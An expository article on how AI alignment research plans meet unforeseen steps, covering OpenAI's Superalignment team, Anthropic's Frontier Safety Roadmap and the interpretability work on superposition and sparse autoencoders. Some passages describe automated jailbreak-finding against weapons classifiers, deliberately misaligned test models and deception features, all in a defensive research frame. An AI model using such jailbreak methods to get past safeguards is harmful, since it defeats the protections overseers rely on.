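# Unforeseen Steps in AI Alignment Research Plans and How to Budget for Them

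## Research roadmaps and what counts as an unforeseen step

Technical research on AI alignment tries to make AI systems pursue what their builders and users intend. Much of it follows long plans. A group picks a goal, such as reading a model's internal reasoning, lists the problems it expects to solve on the way, and starts on them. Partway through, the group often finds that the goal also depends on a problem that wasn't in the plan. Such a problem is an unforeseen step. Anyone who draws up a plan like this, or decides whether to fund one, has to allow time for unforeseen steps without knowing in advance what they will be.

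The field needs new methods because the existing ones have a known limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of shaping a language model, people rate the model's answers and training pushes the model toward answers they rate highly. This works only as far as people can tell good answers from bad. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) concluded that humans will not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so techniques that rely on human supervision will not carry over to such systems. Some researchers have responded by trying to read a network's internal states, others by having one AI system check another's work. A smaller group works on the mathematics of agents in general, and much effort goes into tests for bad behaviour.

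A research agenda is a programme of work aimed at one stated goal, though in practice its boundaries are loose. Arb Research's yearly census of the field, described in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, sorts the work into about 70 agendas. The reviewers concede that the work in an agenda may be linked by similar methods, similar aims, or just who works with whom. A roadmap is an agenda broken into the steps its authors think the goal requires, with or without dates. A required step is a problem that someone must solve before the agenda can reach its goal by the chosen route.

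The steps a plan needs can depend on its route. Guaranteed-Safe AI, one agenda in the census, aims at systems whose outputs provably meet a formal specification. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, this agenda can do without a solution to eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows even where people cannot check the answer). It does need to solve the ontology problem, which is roughly how a system's concepts map onto human ones.

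The length of an agenda matters more because AI systems keep improving while the work goes on. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation organisation METR that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Suppose, for illustration, that the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months. It would then grow eightfold in a year, and nearly triple again if an unforeseen step delayed the agenda by six months. The true rate may be different, and an alignment method does not become outdated in proportion to task length. Still, a method designed for one year's models has to work on the far more capable models of the next year.

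Anthropic considers it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large top-tier research teams, including teams that work on AI itself. If that happens, an alignment agenda due to finish in 2029 will finish after the systems it was meant for have been built. The pace of AI development is partly a matter of choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt but argues for slowing down enough to get through this period safely. The essay gives only an early outline of possible legislation, so a research plan that relies on a slowdown carries political as well as scientific risk.

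### Four tests

The later papers of any research programme contain problems that its early papers did not mention, and most of that is ordinary progress. A new problem counts as an unforeseen step if it passes four tests:

1. A dated earlier plan exists.
2. The step is absent from that plan.
3. Later work by the same programme treats the step as necessary.
4. The goal has not changed.

The date matters because people tend to remember having expected a problem once it is famous, and only a document written before the discovery can show whether they did.

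Judging whether a plan omitted a step is hard because a broad enough heading covers almost anything. OpenAI's 2023 plan included finding "problematic internals" by automated interpretability, and nearly every later difficulty in reading a neural network could go under that heading. A workable rule is to count a step as foreseen only if the plan described the problem specifically enough that a manager could have assigned someone to it. A general warning is not enough. OpenAI also wrote that it would probably add entirely new research areas as it learned more, which was a sensible expectation, but it named none of them and set aside no time for them.

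The requirement that the same programme treat the step as necessary excludes useful side projects, which the programme could drop and still reach its goal. It also excludes outside critics' lists of what the programme has overlooked. The critics may be right, but their points are only predictions about the roadmap until the people doing the work accept them. This test is easiest to apply where an agenda has an identifiable team. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety contrasts Anthropic's Circuits work, a very coherent effort to explain the inner workings of networks, with "iterative alignment", the everyday work of nudging models toward better outputs, which has hundreds of people and no leader. Nobody can say what the roadmap for iterative alignment was in 2023, so there is no way to identify the steps it missed.

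Superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, is the best-known candidate in interpretability.

### Delays, raised goals and cancelled programmes

Three other things can look like an unforeseen step to an outsider, because in each case the programme fails to deliver its promised results on time.

A known step may take longer than planned. Suppose a plan allots three months to training a detector for deceptive answers, and the training takes nine. The plan included the right work but underestimated its duration, so the remedy is a longer estimate for steps of that kind. An unforeseen step instead calls for a time reserve, which is time set aside for required steps that are not yet on the roadmap.

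A programme may also raise its goal. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had chosen to work on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person) because it wanted to aim at the harder target. If it had started with AGI and switched to superintelligence a year later, the switch would have added new problems, but those problems would not have shown that the original plan was incomplete.

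A programme may also end for reasons that have little to do with the research. The clearest case is Superalignment, the team OpenAI announced on July 5, 2023, under Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its efforts. To align that first researcher, the team needed a training method for tasks that people find hard to evaluate, and ways to validate the resulting model through automated searches for bad behaviour and suspicious internals. Finally, it would stress-test the whole pipeline by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its techniques caught them. OpenAI pledged 20% of the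 computing power it had secured to date, over the four years. It also set a demanding standard for success, including evidence and arguments that would convince other researchers that the problem was solved.

The team lasted a little over ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported the company's explanation that it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams and had begun weeks before.

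By the available accounts, the team's problems came mostly from a lack of resources and standing within the company. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to the promised 20%, and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra processors. One of them said OpenAI never made clear how it would calculate the figure, so the team could not tell whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. These sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but Leike complained publicly of the same shortage.

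None of this identifies a missing research problem. The plan included computing power that did not arrive, and it had called for the work in the team's December 2023 paper, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. After the resignations, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that, by Kahn's account, put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future ones safe. They may have concluded that the original plan lacked something, but they did not say what, and they were replying to Leike's criticism. The safest conclusion is that Superalignment provides almost no evidence on whether four years was a reasonable estimate, since the work stopped with more than three years left.

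A research agenda can become inactive without having run into an unforeseen step. The Arb Research census lists agendas known to be inactive in a "Graveyard". Some of these probably did run into something unexpected, but others probably lost a leader or a grant.

### A roadmap that outsiders can score

OpenAI's Superalignment announcement had a deadline but no intermediate dates, and OpenAI said it would share more of its roadmap later. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is much easier to check. Anthropic introduced it in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. Each goal has a target date, and many have a stated confidence level. A log records every change, and an archive page, *Previous goals*, keeps the superseded wordings, so readers can compare the February text with the October text.

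The red-teaming goal shows how this works. Anthropic runs classifiers that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it pays outsiders through a bug bounty to find jailbreaks, inputs that get past the classifiers. On February 19, 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method at least as good as all the bounty participants together by January 1, 2027. It declared "moderate confidence" because it had a technical path in mind but research is hard to predict. It finished on October 6, after 229 of the planned 316 days. The automated system faced the same 8 bounty questions as the human participants, on 3 generations of classifiers. It beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other, taking 24 to 48 hours where the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic's reported comparison covers its biological weapons classifiers, while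 the goal also included chemical weapons, but the result otherwise meets the goal.

The other research and security goals stood as follows at the Roadmap's revision of October 19, 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Reworded July 10, retired October 19, met in part |
| "Moonshot" security research: choose and begin projects | April 1, 2026 | Complete by April 2 |
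| Moonshot: first phase of an extreme-security prototype | May 15, 2026, later September 30 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Moonshot: prototype that ties outputs to specific model weights | September 30, 2026 | Complete, under a new name |
| Fully automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Comprehensive monitoring of internal AI development | January 1, 2027 | Open |
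| Leveling up security across the board | July 1, 2027 | Open, with two areas added October 19 |

The three open goals still have the target dates from Anthropic's May 5 version. Most of the changes to the other goals fall under one of the confusions above.

The extreme-security prototype is an example of a delay. Its first phase was an inventory of components with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic postponed this phase by four and a half months because it wanted the same people and resources for the leveling-up goal, not because a new problem had appeared.

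The leveling-up goal comes closest to gaining an unforeseen step. In October, Anthropic added datacenter physical security and platform security to it because, according to the log, both matter more as the company builds its own datacenters. Anthropic has more to protect than it did in February, so the goal itself seems to have grown. Someone who thinks Anthropic should have planned for its own datacenters from the beginning could reasonably count the additions as unforeseen steps.

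The alignment goal had the most complicated history. Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's published account of the principles it wants Claude to follow. In February, Anthropic promised to update the public text within 90 days of relevant internal updates. Since July, the 90 days have started when it deploys a model trained on the new text. Anthropic calls this a clarification, though it can also make the deadline later. The goal also included a systematic check of training data against the Constitution. Anthropic ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching, and stopped running it routinely. This was the reverse of an unforeseen step, because Anthropic had planned the check and then judged that the goal didn't need it. Since plans can lose steps too, an estimate that counts only additions will be too high.

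The third part was a set of alignment assessments. Anthropic had moderate confidence in the portions that used interpretability and high confidence in the rest. The interpretability work now contributes evidence to all recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models. But Anthropic did less red-teaming of its own alignment arguments than it had intended. This red-teaming includes checking whether its assessments catch models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. One goal is far too little to judge anyone's calibration, but readers can compare Anthropic's confidence with the outcome only because the company wrote its confidence down beforehand.

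Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the Roadmap's goals are non-binding and that Anthropic judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They still think the Roadmap makes it easier to assess how realistic Anthropic's plans are. The goals are also an unusual sample, because Anthropic picked them to be "ambitious but achievable", most had target dates within a year, and several are closer to engineering than to open-ended research. Eight months of changes contain no clear unforeseen step, which is about what one would expect from such goals. This is little evidence about whether unforeseen steps would arise in research that aims to explain how a neural network thinks.

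Agendas of that longer kind mostly publish no target dates. A typical entry in the census, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), gives a theory of how the work would help, some names, an estimate of 30 to 60 full-time staff and a list of outputs, but no target date. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and may well have missed some dates, but the one-line aims in the full review have none either. This limits what anyone can learn from the history of the field. Readers can identify an added step without a schedule by comparing the problems listed in an early paper with those in a later one from the same programme, and the publication dates show when each list appeared. They can identify a delay only if somebody wrote down when the work was supposed to finish.

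## From reading neurons to dictionary learning

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use a trained neural network's internal numbers to work out what procedure the network follows. A network consists of layers of neurons, each of which outputs a single number called its activation. Other numbers, called weights, set how strongly each neuron affects the neurons in the next layer. The field's best-known early plan is *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 10, 2020), which proposed studying networks the way biologists study cells. The group, then at OpenAI, had spent thousands of hours looking at individual neurons, mostly in the image classifier InceptionV1.

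They made three claims, which they labelled speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, which are properties of the input such as a curve or a floppy ear. Each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in a layer, though often it is just one neuron. The second is that weights join features into circuits that people can read as algorithms. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

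The essay has no dates or milestones, but its claims imply that researchers would first find out what the neurons detect, then trace the circuits between them, and finally build statements about a whole network from statements about its circuits. Olah and colleagues thought the last step possible "with sufficient effort". The work did not depend on universality, the claim about different networks, but if that claim turned out false, they would have to study a handful of important models one at a time.

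The early steps went well in InceptionV1. One neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The researchers also had seven kinds of evidence that some other neurons detect curves. For one of these, they set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, using only their understanding of how it worked. The resulting circuit behaved much like the original.

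### The cat-and-car neuron

Other neurons respond to several unrelated things, and are called polysemantic. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When researchers generated images to excite it, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property shared by all three. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read because the ambiguity multiplies. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that one connection has to represent 25 pairs of meanings.

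The problem was known before 2020. A 2017 article on feature visualization showed this neuron and warned that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units", in a passage reproduced in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). The problem also appears outside image models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites 2020 work by Geva and colleagues, who found that neurons in a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

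Olah and colleagues also had an explanation. InceptionV1 has a pure car detector in one layer, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, later layers can still recover the dog feature, and the network has saved a neuron. They called this superposition, and explained that it is possible because a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

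So superposition was foreseen. The 2020 essay described polysemantic neurons as "a major challenge for the circuits agenda" and suggested two remedies: "unfolding" a network so that mixed neurons become pure features, or training networks that have no mixed neurons. This was easily specific enough for a manager to assign someone to the problem.

The essay underestimated how much polysemantic neurons mattered. It drew on experience with vision models, where the typical neuron had seemed understandable, so it treated polysemantic neurons as an obstacle within a programme that was otherwise working. A manager following the essay would have planned to work on them, but would have had no reason to put that work ahead of nearly everything else.

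### Language models without readable neurons

The problem grew when the researchers turned to language models. Olah and some of the others had moved to Anthropic by then. A transformer, the standard design for a language model, alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position. The group reverse-engineered small transformers that had only attention layers, because they could rewrite the mathematics without the intermediate activations. The nonlinear functions in MLP layers prevent this rewriting.

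Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, called the failure to understand MLP layers "a major blocker to further progress". Polysemantic neurons seemed to be especially common in those layers, and despite significant effort, the team had made very little progress on the first MLP layer of any model.

They tried to change the design of the network so that fewer neurons would be polysemantic. In an MLP layer, an activation function converts the total input each neuron receives into its output. Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual function with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

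SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to one, and the largest numbers get most of the total. Multiplying each activation by its fraction therefore suppresses small activations when there are large ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that has a neuron to itself, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training therefore favors giving features their own neurons.

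On their own, SoLU models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, as one would expect if networks benefit from superposition. Adding a normalisation step after SoLU, which rescales the layer's output to a standard size, removed this loss in performance. In blinded tests, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, though the gain was smaller in the largest model.

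The normalisation step probably let superposition back in. When SoLU shrinks a feature because it is spread over many neurons, the rescaling enlarges it again, so a researcher who inspects the activations before the rescaling sees very little of it. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU a net gain, but they thought it might be making some features readable by hiding others. A partly readable network is useful for exploration, but much less useful to someone who needs to know that nothing bad is in the unreadable part.

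### Five features in two dimensions

At that point, superposition was a plausible hypothesis with little direct evidence. Three months later, Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in tiny networks trained on artificial data (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). Because they had made the data, they knew exactly what the features were.

An input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to recover the original:

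h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a grid of weights whose column Wᵢ is the direction that stores feature i. Wᵀ is the same grid with rows and columns exchanged, b is a list of adjustable offsets, or biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

which is the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance Iᵢ.

Suppose a network has five features to store and only two dimensions to store them in. If the features are nearly always present, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and leaves out the other three. If all five are equally important and each is present only 5% of the time, it stores all of them, as five arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

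To see why this works, suppose each arrow has length 1 and only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1. Before the bias and ReLU, the network outputs 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours (the cosine of 72°), and −0.81 for each of the two features further away (the cosine of 144°). ReLU turns the negative values into zero. A small negative bias reduces the false readings of 0.31. It also reduces the reading for feature 1, and the network compensates by lengthening the arrows.

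Errors arise when features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present, their arrows add up to one that points toward feature 2, which lies between them. The network reads back 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent, and only 0.19 for each of the two that are present. Such collisions are less common when features are sparse. With five independent features, each present 5% of the time, two or more are present in about 2% of inputs. If each were present half the time, two or more would be present in 81% of inputs. Sparsity makes the errors rare enough that being able to store more features is worth it.

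Without ReLU, storing more features than dimensions would never help the network, because it couldn't discard the unwanted readings. In the pentagon that the network forms with ReLU, each feature gets two-fifths of a dimension. Elhage and colleagues calculated this fraction by dividing the squared length of a feature's arrow by the sum of all five features' squared overlaps with its direction, which here gives 1 ÷ (1 + 0.19 + 1.31) = 0.4.

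None of this proves that large models work the same way. As evidence that they might, *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that its toy networks reproduce what researchers see in real ones, including clean and polysemantic neurons in the same layer. The paper describes that general pattern as likely to carry over, but the pentagons and other shapes as much less certain to.

### Why the list of features has to be complete

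Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to claim that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Machine learning researchers usually measure a model's average performance on some set of inputs, which is little guide to its behavior in rare or novel situations. A complete list of the model's features would give researchers something to check a universal claim against. They could claim, for instance, that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. They couldn't claim that no deception feature exists, because a model that represents the world will have to represent deception too.

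Superposition makes it hard to list all of a model's features because their directions overlap, so removing one feature from the activations also damages others. Without superposition, researchers could find one meaningful direction, remove it, and search what was left. Elhage and colleagues therefore used "solving superposition" to mean any method that makes such a list possible.

By the following year, superposition had become central to the programme. In a February talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) said that the field's impact on safety would increasingly "rise or fall" on superposition. In May, in *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wrote that there might be a path to claims like "a model will never lie" if researchers could solve "both superposition and scalability", but described even this idea as vague and highly speculative.

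The 2022 paper listed three ways out:

- **Build models without superposition.** In the toy networks this takes only a penalty on activations. The resulting models would be easy to analyse, and even one that performed badly would be a valuable research tool, because researchers would know its true features. The likely cost was performance. Language models store facts about people who turn up less than once in a million words, and superposition may make a model effectively much larger than its neuron count.
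- **Find the features after training.** This leaves the model's performance alone and turns the task into dictionary learning, a standard mathematical problem. The aim is to find a large set of directions such that each activation is a sum of only a few of them. The difficulty is doing this for a large language model.
- **Combine the two.** At the level of superposition that training settles on, a slightly lower level should cost almost nothing, so one could reduce it a little and then find the remaining features more easily.

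The team explored all three. They had expected that building models without superposition would hurt performance, but the approach failed for a different reason. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports training models so sparse that only one neuron could fire at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

Their explanation uses a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together. Each feature determines the next token (a word or piece of a word). If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore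 favours the polysemantic neuron, because its loss is lower.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described a stranger case in a model whose MLP neurons the team had forced to be very sparse. One neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy". Its meaning depended on how strongly it fired, which is even harder to interpret than overlapping directions. The programme had lost one of its approaches, and the remaining work shifted to finding features after training.

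### The sparse autoencoder

Standard dictionary-learning algorithms had problems, including overfitting. Bricken and colleagues also worried that a very powerful algorithm might recover features from the activations that the network itself can't access. They chose a weaker method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reproduce another network's activations from a few active features. An SAE resembles an MLP layer, so it should be roughly as good as the model at untangling features. It can also be trained on very large datasets.

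Here x stands for the activations of one layer of the model. The encoder converts x into feature values f, and the decoder uses these to build a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + a)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are grids of weights, and a and c are biases. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at 1. There are usually many more features than neurons. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

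L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first part is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the SAE fails to reproduce. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the sum of the feature values and is weighted by λ. Fixing the length of the directions prevents the SAE from reducing the penalty by making the values tiny and the directions long.

To illustrate the penalty's effect, suppose a layer has two neurons and its SAE has zero biases and three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct the activation (3, 4) exactly by giving the first feature a value of 3 and the second a value of 4, or by giving only the third feature a value of 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The feature values add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training pushes the SAE toward the reconstruction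 that uses a single feature.

An encoder with rows (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) produces this solution. Multiplying each row by the activation gives −1, −2 and 5, and ReLU turns these into 0, 0 and 5. The penalty lowers the values slightly. If only the third feature is active, the loss is lowest when its value is 4.95 rather than 5, so even in this ideal case the best reconstruction is slightly too small.

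### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues ran their main test on a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, which they considered the simplest language model they profoundly didn't understand. They trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of the MLP activations, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features, and concentrated on one with 4,096 features.

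One of these features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron does anything similar, and the closest match responds to a mixture of non-English languages. An SAE trained on a second model, identical except for its random starting point, produced a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic feature. As expected, removing the Arabic feature makes the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens.

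The team had picked that feature because it was easy to check. To judge typical ones, an annotator scored features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator couldn't form even a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The annotator was one of the authors and the sample covered only 162 features and neurons, but a language model also scored the features higher. In 2026, researchers reopened the question of how interpretable neurons are.

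A control experiment helps rule out the possibility that SAEs find interpretable features in anything. The researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of this SAE's features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

It was less clear whether 4,096 features were all of them, or even what "all" would mean. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. With the best of the larger SAEs, it kept 94.5%. Features also split as the dictionary grew. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing data as text. With 4,096, three did, including one for base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. With 16,384, many more did. Splitting may just show the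 same structure in finer detail, as the researchers suspected, but it makes it harder to say when a list of features is complete.

On October 5, 2023, Anthropic's post *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* announced the paper's results. It said that for the first time the team felt "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science", and that the next challenge would be to scale the method up to frontier models. This proved to be a good forecast about extracting features from larger models. By January 2024, Anthropic had applied SAEs to an 8-layer model and to models with billions of parameters, where some features responded to the same concept in many languages.

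In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on May 21, 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling to the public. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images. When the researchers set its activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Other features responded to deception, flattery and security flaws in code. These features show that the model represents such things, but not that it will or won't act on them.

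There were engineering problems too. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

The October post was too optimistic as a description of the whole agenda, though. The paper it announced left scientific questions open. Bricken and colleagues had spent a long time looking for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, and had found nothing satisfactory. They said they were least able to answer how much of the layer their features explained. The January update also described an attempt on networks that recognise handwritten digits, which the team had expected to be easier than language models but found harder. They found features that looked interpretable, but no clear sign that these were the true ones.

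### Planned and added steps, 2020 to 2024

The table compares the 2020 essay with the later work. Each date is for the document in which the step clearly appears, but the idea behind it may be older.

| Date | Step | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Identify features | In the original plan |
| March 2020 | Resolve polysemantic neurons | In the original plan, with too little weight |
| March 2020 | Trace the circuits that connect features | In the original plan |
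| March 2020 | Build from circuits to whole networks | In the original plan |
| March 2020 | Test whether features recur across networks | In the original plan, but optional |
| September 2022 | List every feature | Added, with a more ambitious goal |
| May 2023 | Make the analysis manageable for very large models | Added |
| October 2023 | Measure how good and how complete a set of features is | Added |
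| January 2024 | Handle superposition across attention heads and across layers | Possible addition |

SoLU and SAEs don't have their own rows because both were attempts to resolve polysemantic neurons. SAEs are close to what the 2020 paper called unfolding a network.

Two of the additions, scaling the analysis and measuring the quality of a set of features, are fairly clear. In 2020 Olah and colleagues imagined spending thousands of hours tracing neurons, which doesn't work for a model with millions of neurons and probably many more features. By 2023 Olah was treating scalability as a separate problem, and hoped that features would fall into organised families or that AI systems could do much of the analysis. The 2020 essay already noted that the field had no agreed way to evaluate its results, but researchers who study neurons at least have units they can count. Researchers who have to construct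 the units themselves also need a way to tell whether they have the right ones.

The other two are debatable. Strong safety guarantees require a complete list, but the 2020 essay didn't aim for such guarantees. InceptionV1 has no attention heads, so superposition in attention heads can't arise there, and Anthropic was still studying it in toy models in January 2024. The original plan had four required steps, and it gained two more, or four if the debatable ones are included.

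The longest documented delay came from a planned step. Almost 43 months passed between the essay that named superposition and the paper that extracted convincing features from a one-layer language model. Extending that result to Claude 3 Sonnet took less than eight more months.

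## What sparse autoencoders left unexplained

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026). The unexplained variance, up to 35%, is the reconstruction error, which researchers also call dark matter. It was one of several problems that became visible only after SAEs had begun to extract convincing features from language models.

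The usual measure of reconstruction error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is an activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and x̄ is the average activation. Both sums run over a large sample of tokens. An SAE with perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and one that always outputs the average activation has an FVU of 1.

FVU counts all variance equally, including variance that hardly affects what the model writes. Shi and colleagues mention an SAE that used 593 features for a single high-variance direction, although changing that direction had no effect after the first position in a text. Researchers therefore also replace the activations with the reconstruction, as Bricken and colleagues did, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. They use the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability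 the model gave to the token that came next.

Papers often convert this into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L_model)

L₀ is the loss when researchers set the activations to zero. In the middle of a large model, this destroys nearly all of the model's ability to predict text, so L₀ is very high and almost any SAE gets a high score. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the intact model, 2.3 with the SAE, and 13 with the activations set to zero. Loss recovered is 10.7 ÷ 11, or 97%. But if developers had to increase training compute tenfold to lower the loss from 2.3 to 2.0, inserting the SAE cancels the benefit of nine-tenths of the training compute.

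Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, made this comparison for real SAEs, using published curves that relate a language model's loss to its training compute. He estimated that inserting one state-of-the-art SAE at one layer usually makes a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the compute. The best result he knew of was about a tenth, for OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4. Tracing a circuit can require SAEs at many layers, which may do more damage. The estimates are rough because most papers don't report enough to do the conversion and the right curve for a given model is hard to find. An SAE can be useful despite a large loss, but a reconstruction that performs like a much weaker model is little help in ruling out a behaviour in a frontier model.

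### Errors that larger SAEs repeat

If reconstruction error consisted of features that the SAE lacked room for, a larger SAE would fix it. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the errors. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of three open models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and ran existing SAEs on them. They then tried to predict each error from the original activation using linear regression, fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on the rest.

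The errors were surprisingly predictable. According to the paper's summary, a linear function of the activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm, or length. The detailed results vary with the model, layer and SAE, from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the squared norm. Shi and colleagues caution that "about half" isn't necessarily half of the total variance, because the score is an average that counts each coordinate of the error equally, even though some vary much more than others.

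Larger SAEs also mostly fail on the same contexts as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues predicted much of the token-by-token variation in a large SAE's errors by multiplying a small SAE's squared errors by a constant.

They then split the error into the part that the regression predicts and the rest, which they called nonlinear error. In the middle layers, with the number of active features per token fixed, the predictable part shrank as SAEs grew, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. The nonlinear part also seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features. A new SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, modestly more than the 54% for one trained on the predictable part. A better method of choosing the feature values, with the same dictionary, reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

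For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the fitted curve, as Shi and colleagues give it, is

FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 · d^(−0.317)

where d is the number of features in the SAE. With 16,384 features, the formula gives an FVU of 31%. With 64 times as many, about a million, it gives 22%. Another 128-fold increase, to 134 million, brings it down only to 19%, and no increase brings it below 18.6%.

If the curve holds, making SAEs larger would not be enough to complete this step. But the floor is extrapolated beyond the largest SAEs tested, and it applies to only one way of training them. Other changes can reduce some of the error. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, and these explained 15–20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs. Most of the gain came from reducing the predictable part of the error, and the error that remained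 was more purely nonlinear. This helps someone studying medical answers, but a complete account of a general-purpose model would need many such SAEs and would still have to deal with the nonlinear error.

### Features that fail to fire

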